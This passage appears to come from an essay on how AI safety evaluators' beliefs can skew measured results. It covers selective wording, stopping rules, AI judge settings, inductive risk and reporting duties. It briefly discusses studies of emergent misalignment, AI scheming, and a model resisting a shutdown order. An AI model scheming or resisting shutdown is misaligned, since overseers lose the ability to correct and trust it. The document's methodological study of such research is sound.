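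The doctors were good at recognising rigour and had more confidence in the better trials, but they had less confidence in a trial if a drug company had paid for it. MM&M, a trade magazine for medical marketers, reported that they were half as willing to prescribe drugs from company-funded trials. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down high-quality and low-quality studies by similar amounts. This concerned the researchers, who thought rigour should be one of the main factors in a trial's credibility, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012).

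A rigorous method leaves less room for the sponsor's wishes to affect the result, so one would expect readers to discount an unpopular sponsor's study less when its method is rigorous. If they don't, an evaluator with a declared cause could write its questions in advance, publish every transcript and hire outside markers, and readers would still discount its findings as much as those of a campaigner who did none of this.

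The doctors may have had a point, however. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) takes their side. A summary of one trial reveals only some of the ways a sponsor can influence the evidence. The company may have compared its drug with a weak one, or left three disappointing trials unpublished, and a rigorous fourth trial doesn't fix that. A campaigning group could similarly publish one flawless chatbot test after dropping several that found nothing, and readers would be right to keep some doubt until they knew about the others.

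The doctors in the experiment knew that the trials weren't real and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures, so they may have paid more attention to the funding line than they would in their normal work.

### Scientists who take a side

The experiments discussed so far were about money. Researchers have also studied scientists who declare a political position or a value, which is closer to the situation of METR or the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

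John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University surveyed 1,235 Americans about a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson. Participants read a short biography of Wilson and a single Facebook post, as a co-author explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*. Wilson's credibility fell in only one of the six versions of the post, in which he supported building new nuclear power plants, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Urging people to act on climate change didn't hurt his credibility, and neither did another specific recommendation.

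The researchers concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate. Simon Donner, a climate scientist quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the result but warned colleagues not to treat it as permission to say anything they liked. The result is also only modest reassurance for an evaluator, because participants were rating a man who had posted on Facebook and didn't have to decide whether his measurements were right.

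Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, came closer to this. They showed 494 people a slide by Riley Spence, also a fictional scientist, who had examined the evidence on BPA, a chemical in many plastics. Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. Some slides also stated either that economic growth should be a top national priority or that public health should be. Participants rated Spence on seven-point scales.

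Mentioning economic growth lowered Spence's rating by 0.75 points on a scale that combined honesty, competence and similar qualities, and mentioning public health lowered it by 0.31. No group of participants rated Spence significantly higher for stating a value, even if they agreed with it. Among people who put public health first, trust in Spence fell by 0.92 points when Spence declared the same priority and then concluded that BPA was harmful. These readers shared Spence's values but still grew suspicious when the conclusion matched them. A safety group that declares its concern about AI risks and then finds a model dangerous is in the same position.

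The penalty was smaller when Spence recommended a policy instead of assessing the evidence. In this second experiment, with 482 people, a statement in favour of public health had no overall effect. Perhaps people expect values in a recommendation but not in a finding.

But the trust penalty for disclosing a value may not be real. Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the first experiment with 988 people and a better trust scale. Spence's trust rating was 4.94 out of 7 with a disclosed value and 5.05 without one, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143). The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.28 points to a very slight gain. This study was larger and deserves more weight, although its sample had far more liberals than conservatives.

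Spence's conclusion made a much bigger difference. Participants rated Spence 5.47 for finding that BPA was harmful and 4.48 for finding that it wasn't, and Elliott and colleagues had seen a similar gap. If people react to AI tests the same way, an evaluator who reports danger will look more trustworthy than one who reports safety, whatever either has disclosed. Readers who want to correct for a worried evaluator's beliefs would then start out trusting its reports of danger too much.

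The type of value mattered too. After Hicks and Lobato controlled for participants' own values, a scientist who put public health first scored about 0.6 points higher than one who put economic growth first. Evaluators who say they want to protect children probably risk little by disclosing that aim. The public's reaction is harder to predict for evaluators who say they want to prevent AI from disempowering humanity, a danger many people regard as science fiction.

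More recent work covers AI, but from the developer's side. In *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* (2025), American adults read a first-person story by a scientist building AI for medical diagnosis. The paper advises scientists to share their altruistic motives rather than their credentials or ambitions. Another experiment, *How Values Guide Trust* (2025), found that people's own values affect how they come to trust the scientific authorities that manage technological risks.

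This research is mostly about how scientists can gain or keep trust, and an appealing statement of motives would presumably raise trust in a bad test as well as a good one. The coin-jar experiment could measure whether disclosure brought people closer to the truth, because its question had a right answer. The studies of Wilson and Spence measured only how people felt about a scientist, so they can't show whether knowing someone's convictions helps readers judge a result. None of them involved a campaigning organisation or an AI evaluation.

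### From the public to regulators

An AI evaluator's most important readers are often officials, whose expertise may not help them handle a disclosure better. The best evidence available comes from Kesselheim's doctors, whose training helped them tell a good trial from a bad one but didn't stop them from discounting both by about the same amount. A regulator reading a summary from an evaluator with a known cause could easily do the same.

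Regulators have some advantages over a doctor with three summaries and a questionnaire. They can ask for the transcripts or pay someone else to run the test again. They may also see the same evaluator's work many times. If a regulator had five of a group's chatbot tests repeated, and the repeats gave error rates about three percentage points lower on average, it could subtract three points from the group's next result without knowing anything about the group's politics. The correction would be rough, and would stop working if the group switched to a different sort of test, but it would at least be a specific amount. An evaluator who expects this kind of checking also has less reason to exaggerate.

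The regulator would still benefit from knowing what the group believes. If the group campaigns for access to voting, officials could look first at how it scored the borderline answers. They could also choose a second evaluator with different beliefs, who would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

Elliott (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Transparency in Science*, notes that scientists can be open about many things, for different audiences and reasons. A parent deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot may want only a sentence about who ran the test and what they campaign for. A regulator needs to know which decisions the evaluator's beliefs could have affected, and how different decisions would have changed the result. For the voting test, that means printing all three percentages.

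## How can an evaluator's convictions change a measured result?

The evaluator in the invented voting test could count the same answers in three ways. But counting comes near the end, after the evaluator has made many other decisions. Someone with strong convictions could slightly favor the same side in every decision, perhaps without noticing, and still publish a report in which every sentence is true.

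### From the first question to the headline

An evaluator starts by choosing a behaviour to test. A group that fears deceptive AI will probably test whether a model lies, and a group that thinks AI companies are too cautious might test whether it refuses harmless requests. Both reports could be accurate, but people who read only one would get a lopsided picture of the model.

The evaluator then picks questions. After extra training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, some models give hostile or harmful answers on a wide range of subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study relied on eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions, but 6% on 48 preregistered questions,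 which the researchers had recorded before they ran the test. Questions selected this way can show that the effect exists, as Schreiber and Goldstein accept, but they are a poor way to find out how common it is.

*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) reports that simple changes to a prompt can cut the number of safe answers from some models by more than half. An evaluator's convictions can influence such changes during what looks like ordinary debugging. If a prompt produces no misbehaviour, a suspicious evaluator will wonder whether the model understood the task and will rewrite the prompt. A hopeful evaluator is more likely to wonder about this when the model does misbehave. Both fix real problems, but mostly the ones that keep them from getting the result they expect.

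The evaluator must next decide which tools to give the model and how hard to work at getting it to perform well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which is guidance from nine national governments and the European Union for outside evaluators, warns that too little effort at this can make a model look less capable than it is. But the right amount of effort depends on the purpose of the evaluation. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* accepts either of two aims, measuring a model's best performance or measuring its performance in expected real use. An evaluator who wants to warn people will be drawn to measuring best performance, while one who wants to reassure them will be drawn to measuring expected use, so the same model could look dangerous in one report and harmless in the other.

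Developers also influence this decision, because they control access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that more access and time would help evaluators find dangerous abilities they now miss, and would reduce false alarms because evaluators could rerun their tests.

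Small tests produce more extreme results than large ones, in both directions, so an evaluator who runs several small tests has a wider range of results to choose from. If a model misbehaves 5% of the time, a run of 20 trials will show no failures about 36% of the time, and three or more (at least 15%) about 8% of the time. A run of 200 will usually show between 4 and 16 failures, or 2% to 8%.

Evaluators must then grade the answers, and they increasingly use another AI model to do it. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests and had a single AI judge grade them using 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, mostly because of superficial differences in phrasing. GPT-4.1's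 share ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. DeepSeek V3 ranked worst under every version, but models in the middle of the ranking often swapped places. Zhang did not establish which version was the most accurate, so an evaluator choosing among them would have had little basis for the choice except whether the results looked right.

Some grading instructions contain an opinion. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) call for stronger evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour by AI. They found that many studies of emergent misalignment use leading phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful" in their prompts. A human marker who read that phrase with every answer would probably grade more strictly.

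The evaluator also needs a threshold for failure. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 100 and anything below 30 counts as misaligned. Counting scores of exactly 30 as well can change the result, because AI judges often give round numbers. When Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on which judge they used and whether they counted scores exactly on the threshold.

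Finally, the evaluator chooses when to stop, which result to put in the headline, and what to compare it with. Gupta and colleagues gave a small model extra training on harmless material about unpopular tastes in art and design, and 5.88% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. An evaluator who reported a rate of 8% after training on insecure code, without such a comparison, would say nothing false, but readers would attribute too much of the misalignment to the insecure code.

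### Ten wordings, twenty trials each

Choosing a headline can do a lot of damage by itself, even if every earlier decision was sound. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of trials, whatever the wording of the prompt. An evaluator who expects trouble tries 10 wordings and runs 20 trials of each. The chance that any one wording shows two or fewer failures is

0.95^20 + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19 + 190 × 0.05^2 × 0.95^18 ≈ 0.9245.

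The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two failures. All ten wordings will stay at two or fewer with probability 0.9245^10, or about 46%. The chance that at least one wording shows three or more failures, a rate of 15% or higher, is therefore

1 − 0.9245^10 ≈ 54%.

So the evaluator is slightly more likely than not to end up with a wording that appears to triple the true rate. It can then accurately report that the model, when asked in this way, misbehaved in 3 of 20 trials. It may even have a plausible theory about why that wording brought out the bad behaviour. But in this example the wording had no effect, and the evaluator has picked, from ten equivalent batches, the one that happened to contain the most misbehaviour.

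Suppose the report also states, "Most of us think there is a serious risk of losing control of AI." A reader might halve the figure to 7.5%, which is still too high. The same reader would also halve the 15% reported by an equally worried evaluator who tried one wording, ran 200 trials and counted 30 failures. Because the two evaluators hold the same belief, the reader can't tell from a statement of that belief which figure to correct.

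Reporting the denominator helps readers interpret the result. If the first evaluator reports that it ran 200 trials across 10 wordings and saw 10 failures in total, readers can calculate the 5% failure rate. Even if they learn only that there were 10 wordings, they can see that the chance of one bad batch was about 50%.

A prompt's wording sometimes affects how a model behaves, and pooling the results for all wordings could hide a dangerous prompt. The evaluator can check by running the suspicious wording again, say 200 more times, and excluding the original 20 trials. A model with a true rate of 5% would almost never misbehave in 30 of those 200 trials, so if the rate stays near 15%, the wording matters.

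An evaluator who hopes for a clean result can get one from the same model by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose it plans 200 trials but checks the results after every 20, and stops as soon as the failure rate is 2.5% or lower, half the true rate of 5%. There is a 36% chance that the first 20 trials are all clean, in which case it stops and reports no failures. The chance that it stops with a rate that low at any of the ten checks is about 54%. If it had run all 200 trials before looking, the chance would have been only about 6%.

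Stopping early can feel responsible, since trials cost money and the model seems fine. Publishing the count gives readers some protection, because they can see that "0 of 20" is a small test. A model that misbehaves 14% of the time would still pass all 20 trials about once in 20 attempts. But readers also need to know that the evaluator planned 200 trials and why it stopped at 20.

### One dataset and 71 teams

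These examples show what a determined or careless evaluator could do, but not that convictions push researchers' choices in one direction. The most direct evidence comes from Borjas and Breznau's *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (*Science Advances*, January 2026).

They used data from an earlier experiment in which 71 teams, with 158 researchers in total, analysed the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care and housing. Before the analysis, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, which ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

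Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it raised support for social programmes, while teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. Among the estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% from pro-immigration teams. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size, Borjas and Breznau estimated an average gap of 0.085 points between the two groups, roughly the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the estimates.

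Five decisions together accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. These included whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as yearly net migration, which countries to cover, and whether to combine attitudes to different programmes into one score. No single decision had much effect, but only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive ones.

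Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's published numbers but argued that the result depended on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau's classification of disciplines had effectively removed 80 estimates by four teams, which went against the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the classification, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also vanished when they measured and weighted the estimates as an earlier paper on the same data had done. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, quotes their finding that none of 81 reasonable alternative analyses showed a significant effect.

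Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the claim of a coding error was "simply false" and that their conclusions needed no correction. In their original paper, they had run 883 variations and found an effect in 88%, though at a looser standard of significance. The two pairs of researchers analysed the same data and disagreed about whether researchers' analyses follow their beliefs.

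The critics seem to be right that the evidence is weak. The unadjusted average estimates were 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, a small difference, and only nine of the 71 teams counted as anti-immigration. Borjas and Breznau called their evidence exploratory. The experiment can't show how much conviction usually shifts a result. But nobody disputes that competent teams with the same data and question got very different answers, so a team's convictions could have made a large difference to its result.

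Researchers have since run similar experiments on AI agents, which lets them assign the beliefs at random and record every step. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the immigration data and a short paragraph stating a view for or against immigration. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

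The gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the unadjusted gap between human teams. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with people's attitudes, the agents' gap shrank but did not disappear. The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose a model to report. In one case, two agents saw almost the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and added controls. Both responses were reasonable, as were the two evaluators' decisions about when to rewrite a prompt.

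Reviewers rarely caught this. Across four topics, 86% of the agents' analyses passed an AI review for major errors. In a sample of 40 analyses, 78% won approval from most of the human experts who examined them. A competent reviewer of a single AI evaluation could similarly find nothing wrong with it, because the problem lies in the analyses that the evaluator tried and left out.

But an agent told to hold a belief may act it out more faithfully than a person would, and other results suggest that belief alone has a smaller effect. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran about 5,000 analyses with AI agents on three datasets. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. The gap between agents told it was implausible and agents encouraged to hunt for support was much larger, at 34 to 66 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues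 add that earlier studies of human teams found only weak links between researchers' prior beliefs about a hypothesis and their results.

Perhaps beliefs matter more when an analyst tries a hundred models before choosing one, as Miao's agents had to. If so, readers of AI evaluations should worry more about the number of attempts than about the evaluator's opinions. A mildly interested evaluator who tries fifty prompts has far more opportunity to tilt the finding after seeing results than a convinced one who runs a single planned test.

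### Which mistake is worse?

Philosophers of science have a well-known argument, called inductive risk, that evaluators can't keep their values out of a test however carefully they plan it. In the classic version, from 1953, Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, and that this decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. He observed that people would want much more certainty that a drug contained no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.

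The same reasoning applies to declaring a model dangerous. Suppose an evaluator thinks that missing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. If the model has probability p of being dangerous, the expected harm is 9p from staying quiet and 1 − p from sounding the alarm, so the evaluator should sound the alarm once p passes 10%. An evaluator who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should wait until p passes 50%. If both agree on every fact about a model and put the chance that it is dangerous at 30%, the first would sound the alarm and the second would not.

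In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to decisions that researchers make well before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists studying rats exposed to dioxin had to decide whether borderline slides of liver tissue showed tumours. AI evaluators have to make similar decisions about borderline answers. Suppose that out of 200 answers about poisons, 10 are clearly dangerous and 12 are vague enough that experts disagree. Counting only the clear cases gives a rate of 5%, and including the vague ones gives 11%. A grader who dreads missing a dangerous answer will lean towards 11%, and there may be no fact about the answers that shows this is wrong.

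Company rankings have a version of this problem when information is missing. Buck, who works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a choice between giving a company a bad score for what it won't disclose and making a best guess. AI Lab Watch, which rates AI companies on safety, at first gave Google a poor security rating because Google had disclosed little about it, which made the ratings less credible to some Google DeepMind staff. Giving bad scores for nondisclosure gives companies a reason to disclose more, but some careful, secretive companies will get worse grades than they deserve.

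Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. An evaluator can largely follow this approach by reporting 10 clear cases and 12 borderline ones, and letting a regulator decide whether to count the borderline ones. But someone still has to decide which answers are borderline. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, and pointed out that a scientist who settles on a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what that probability is.

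So evaluators can reduce the influence of values but probably can't eliminate it, and some kinds of influence are still unacceptable. Douglas distinguishes between using values to decide how much evidence is enough and using them in place of evidence. An evaluator may reasonably count borderline answers as dangerous because missing a dangerous one would be terrible, provided it does so for every model. Counting them that way because a higher number would help its campaign is not acceptable.

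Some people go further and say that researchers should accept weaker evidence of warning signs because an AI catastrophe would be so bad. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a paper on scheming research, Christopher Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2025) reject this. They argue that researchers who adjust their reading of the evidence to suit the stakes invite groupthink, and that work which isn't credible damages the whole field. That seems right about a measured rate. If a model misbehaves 5% of the time, the prospect of catastrophe doesn't change that figure, though a government can still decide that it is far too high.

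### Looking for the worst case

Some tests try to find the worst thing a model can do instead of estimating how often it misbehaves. Suspicious evaluators may be better at these tests, because someone who is sure a flaw exists is likely to keep looking for it.

An evaluator's convictions can change a result by changing how long they look for a flaw. Suppose an attack gets past a model's safeguards once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who gives up after 20 attempts has a 2% chance of seeing it succeed. After 1,000 attempts the chance is 63%, and after 3,000 it is 95%. A flaw this rare can still matter, because millions of people may use the model and some will try very hard to break it. A tester who expects to find nothing will probably stop too soon, so a clean result from them is weak evidence that the model is safe. Someone convinced that the model is dangerous will keep going, try stranger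 ideas and distrust an easy pass.

Trying ten wordings and reporting the worst is also a sensible method for this kind of search. Three failures in 20 trials show that the model can misbehave in that way, and the seven or so failures under other wordings don't count against that finding. The method misleads only when the evaluator or a journalist takes the result to mean that the model misbehaves 15% of the time. Conviction that improves the search will usually bias the estimate, because searching means looking for the trials that an honest estimate must not favour.

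Committed testers can also fool themselves. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their own child and taught her 132 signs. When Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", she seemed to have invented a phrase. The researchers badly wanted the project to succeed, relied on striking anecdotes like this one, and did not keep enough track of the signing that made no sense.

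Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in scheming research. Many AI safety researchers are sincerely worried about AI, and a small, close-knit group has written most of the papers. Some well-known claims rest on anecdotes, and some experiments lack a control condition that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. For example, a model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down may be reacting to conflicting instructions rather than trying to survive. It might waver in the same way if the conflict were about something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend. Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that AI could scheme. They want better experiments because they take the danger seriously, and they praise the field for publishing its code and data.

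One researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies welcomed the paper and agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need controls. The researcher thought controls matter less when the aim is to disprove a claim such as "the model always follows its rules", because a single real exception is enough. The researcher also defended describing models in terms of beliefs and goals, which Summerfield and colleagues had criticised. The ape studies, the researcher suggested, might have been closer to the truth than the comparison implied.

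The reply is persuasive about rules that are supposed to have no exceptions, but weaker when the evaluator has, in effect, told the model to misbehave. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) makes the related point that experiments may show only that a model can scheme when deliberately prompted, not that it tends to. The paper recommends monitoring real-world incidents as well. That would avoid contrived prompts, but calculating how often incidents occur also requires the total number of conversations, including millions of uneventful ones, and few people outside the AI companies know that number.

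Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, was largely responsible for ending the ape language research, even though he had wanted it to succeed. He hoped to take his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to Africa one day as an interpreter among wild chimps. He also decided to record every interaction between Nim and his trainers and count the signs. After many hours with the tapes, he saw that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and he published the negative result.

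## What would reporting embarrassing facts require of an evaluation?

Terrace disclosed that his own tapes undermined the claim that Nim, a chimpanzee, could talk. If he had kept quiet, few people would have watched the tapes, and Nim would still have seemed able to talk. Under Careless's fourth rule, advocacy journalists should show the same kind of honesty by reporting embarrassing facts, including ones that help the other side.

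Journalists get some outside help in keeping this rule, because a rival paper can report the benefits that the publisher in Anytown played down. An evaluator's omission is harder for outsiders to catch when the missing material is a folder of 300 answers on a laptop that perhaps two people know about.

Rival evaluators are also scarce. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold about half the time.

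### Selective reporting for a good cause

An evaluator who leaves out an awkward result isn't necessarily dishonest. In 2010 two obesity researchers, Mark Cope and David Allison, used the term "white hat bias" for the distortion of research "in the service of what may be perceived as righteous ends". *Do Scientists Mislead?*, by Lusk, describes how they took two studies of soda that had found statistically significant effects on some measures of weight but not on others. They then checked whether people who later cited the studies mentioned all of these results or only the convenient ones.

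The American Beverage Association's *top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles* reports that fewer than a third of the citing papers described the overall findings accurately, and more than two-thirds exaggerated the evidence that drinking less soda would reduce weight or obesity. The association is the soft-drink industry's trade body and had an obvious interest in spreading these figures. Campaigners therefore have a selfish reason not to exaggerate, since the industry they criticise will be glad to point it out.

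Righteousness may not explain all of this, because scientists in general like to cite positive results. The James Lind Library's *Citation bias* describes a review in which articles with statistically significant results were cited 1.6 times as often as those without, while an article's quality made no difference. Cope and Allison's count can't show how many authors wanted to protect people from soda rather than just cite a clear result.

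*The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for people who review public health research, calls white hat bias considerably overstated and treats financial conflicts as more serious. It cites a 2018 review of studies on whether sugary drinks harm health, in which the odds of a weak or null conclusion were 57.3 times as high in industry-related studies as in independent ones. If one in ten independent studies reached such a conclusion, that ratio would imply that about 86% of the industry-related ones did. By contrast, *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* objects that people ignore such bias when no company is involved in the research. It lists breastfeeding, sweeteners and, more recently, ultra-processed food as topics where white hat bias has appeared.

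Both complaints can be right. On this evidence, a developer testing its own product deserves more suspicion than a campaigner does, but the campaigner still deserves some. The researchers Cope and Allison wrote about were misdescribing studies that anyone could look up. The temptation to mislead is probably greater for evaluators, because nobody can check a run they never published.

### Duties that a stranger can check

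Readers can check whether a report includes a particular number more easily than they can check whether the evaluators were honest. Suppose the group that campaigns for access to voting collects 300 answers from each of five chatbots and finds error rates of 12%, 9%, 4%, 2% and 2%. It announces that chatbots give voters wrong information "up to 12% of the time".

The announcement is true, but only 87 of the 1,500 answers were wrong, an overall error rate of 5.8%. The group should publish both figures. It should also name the two chatbots that had error rates of 2%, even though this doesn't help its campaign, because voters would probably find those names more useful than the headline.

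Suppose the group also put 300 different questions in Spanish to one of the chatbots, found no errors, and dropped that part because there was nothing to report. Readers still need that result, and they need to know how large a problem the test could have missed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators choose a target detectable rate in advance and report the claim their data can support instead of the raw observation. A chatbot with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of answering all 300 questions without a mistake, so the group can say that the Spanish error rate is probably below 1%. With only 30 questions, it could say only that the rate was probably below 10%.

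The group also needs a control condition that shows what answers voters would have got without a chatbot. If volunteers using an ordinary search engine get 11% of the same questions wrong, the worst chatbot is about as good as what people already use, but if they get only 1% wrong, the chatbot is much worse. An evaluator who ran this comparison and left it out has broken Careless's rule, and one who never ran it should admit that.

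Reporting uncertainty can be embarrassing too, because it often spoils a ranking. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is guidance from the Canadian ministry that houses the country's AI Safety Institute. It gives the example of a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A model that scored 87 might be no better. Similarly, the gap between the voting group's two worst chatbots, 9% and 12% on 300 answers each, could easily be due to chance.

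The group's duties continue after publication. If it repeats the test a month later and the worst chatbot's error rate is 7%, it should add that result to the original page, whatever it thinks the explanation is. If an election office points out that the answer key contained an old deadline, and that four of the 36 answers marked wrong were right, the original rate falls to 10.7%. The group should correct the press release as well as the report, because far more people will have read the press release.

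### How far the reporting schemes go

Researchers and governments have written several schemes that cover parts of this list. The checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most exact on counts and uncertainty. It is for AI developers testing whether their models could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. Under STREAM, the developer states how many test items it used, how many times it ran them and how uncertain the scores are. It also reports results under alternative conditions, and states what finding would have proved its conclusion wrong and whether it had registered that beforehand.

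Another item on the checklist covers notable disagreements about how to interpret the results. This fits the spirit of Careless's rule, because a company might have to publish that some of its own experts were more worried about the model than the official conclusion suggests.

STREAM applies to one kind of test in one field, though McCaslin and colleagues think others could extend it fairly easily. It also covers each test separately, so a developer could fill in every line for three benchmarks and never mention a fourth.

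The Canadian guidance is much broader and applies to developers, government agencies and outside evaluators. It says evaluators should, at a minimum, explain what the test is for, how it works, which model and settings they used, how far readers can rely on the result, and any potential conflicts of interest. The list doesn't include null results or abandoned runs. The guidance also says evaluators should be open about their relationship with the developer and their "interests in the evaluation". A campaign for a new law arguably counts as an interest, but an evaluator could easily read the phrase to mean only financial interests.

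*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on embarrassing facts about the evaluator. An audit card records who the auditors are, who chose and paid them, how much access and time they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work. It also covers the test's purpose and method, though the paper mostly refers readers to other guidance for details of the method.

One study scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information on a topic and 2 for a thorough account. The reports averaged 1.30 for discussing their limitations, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for "integrity", which covers how the auditors got the job and who paid them. Only three reports scored above zero on integrity, and all came from developers (two from Google and one from Cohere). The seven reports by METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute all scored zero,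 which is awkward for organisations whose appeal depends largely on their independence, even if some of them explain their funding elsewhere.

Staufer and colleagues judged only how thoroughly each report described the work, so a high score wouldn't have proved that the evaluation was good. A report that admitted to having no outside review, and justified this, would have earned full marks for that topic.

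Evaluators may also ignore a scheme that gives them another form to fill in. Reuel and colleagues try to avoid this by using software to assemble public information into an evaluation card for each result. The cards also show what is missing. They reveal that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and that the median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the scheme covers. When a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside reports filled in 16.6% of the fields needed to repeat the test, and the developers' reports filled in none.

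But software can collect only what somebody has published. Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave pilot runs and commitments made before a test to separate registration systems. That keeps the workload down, but the voting group's card would not show that it had dropped its Spanish questions.

The Evals-Consensus project has tried to get people with different interests to agree on good practice. It uses the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported that the project had preregistered its protocol and was consulting people from policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported that by the summer the project had held a public consultation and published its first guidance. The guidance covers how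 evaluators construct, document, maintain, use and report their tests. Individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement supporting it.

Critics would find it harder to dismiss guidance like this as the preference of one school of thought, which is an advantage given the dispute over METR. But people who disagree tend to settle on what they can all accept, so they are most likely to omit the practices with the greatest chance of embarrassing somebody.

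### Writing the plan down first

Readers can't tell from the final report alone what it leaves out. If the evaluator has preregistered its question, method and planned analysis, they can compare the report with that plan. For example, if the voting group's plan lists questions in English and Spanish but its report covers only English, readers can ask what happened to the Spanish questions.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) includes such a plan in a wider proposal for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed or designated outside bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. Before testing, an IVO would write down its question, the version of the system, the intended use, the people affected, its methods, and the evidence it would need to reach a conclusion.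 It would also list the access it needs, and the body that oversees IVOs would judge whether those requests were proportionate. The IVO could change the plan later but would have to document and justify each change.

The final report would separate the findings of planned tests from those of further exploration. An evaluator who tried ten extra wordings and found one with a 15% failure rate could still report that result, but in a section on exploration, so readers would know not to rely on it yet.

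Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid outcome, so that a company can't game an assessment by withholding information. AI Lab Watch could have used this option when it had to choose between giving Google a bad score for security and guessing. But an evaluator needs some courage to report that it doesn't know, since it may have spent months and a donor's money on the assessment.

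An honest record of changes can make an evaluation look terrible, even though evaluators change things all the time while debugging a test. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a preregistered audit of how models rank against one another, logged 147 amendments to its plan. The audit kept every negative result and had to halt and redo four defective runs. A hostile reader could use the 147 amendments against it, but an evaluator who reports no changes has probably just not counted them.

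Preregistration mostly stops evaluators from changing their minds after they see the results. It doesn't make the original question fair, so an evaluator could still register a loaded one, such as "What number do I text my vote to?" An evaluator could also run the test, look at the answers and only then register the plan.

A plan written in advance suits some tests better than others. Someone searching for the worst thing a model can do has to follow hunches, which a fixed list of prompts would prevent. For that kind of test, the plan could instead set the number of testers, the hours they will spend and what counts as a success, and require a log of every attempt.

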